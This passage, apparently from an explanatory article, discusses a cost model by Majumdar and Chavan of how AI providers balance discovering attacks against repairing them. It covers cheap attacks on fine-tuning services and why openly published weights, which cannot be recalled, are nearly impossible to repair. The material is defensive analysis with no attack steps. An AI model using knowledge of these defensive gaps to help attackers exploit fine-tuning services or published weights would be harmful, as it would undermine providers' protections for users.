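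Repair is especially valuable when attacks are cheap. For the cheapest attacks in Majumdar and Chavan's calculations, the best plan put all the extra money into repair, for a total cost of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could improve only discovery. These values are illustrative and not based on data from real attacks. Still, an attack on a fine-tuning service can be very cheap, so a service that spends everything on checks before deployment is probably making a mistake.

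The model also suggests why published weights are so hard to defend. This is an inference, because Majumdar and Chavan assume a repair rate above zero and do not apply the model to published weights. A provider can't recall downloaded copies, so its repair rate is close to zero. At a repair rate of 0.01, the attacker in the example would stay out only if the discovery rate were at least 500, and the required discovery rate grows without limit as the repair rate approaches zero.

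The attacker's benefit would not last forever, because a published model becomes less useful as better ones appear. This decline works like a slow repair rate that the provider doesn't control. If that rate were 0.1, the provider would still need a discovery rate of 50, and even that assumes it could fix the weaknesses it finds in a model it has already published.
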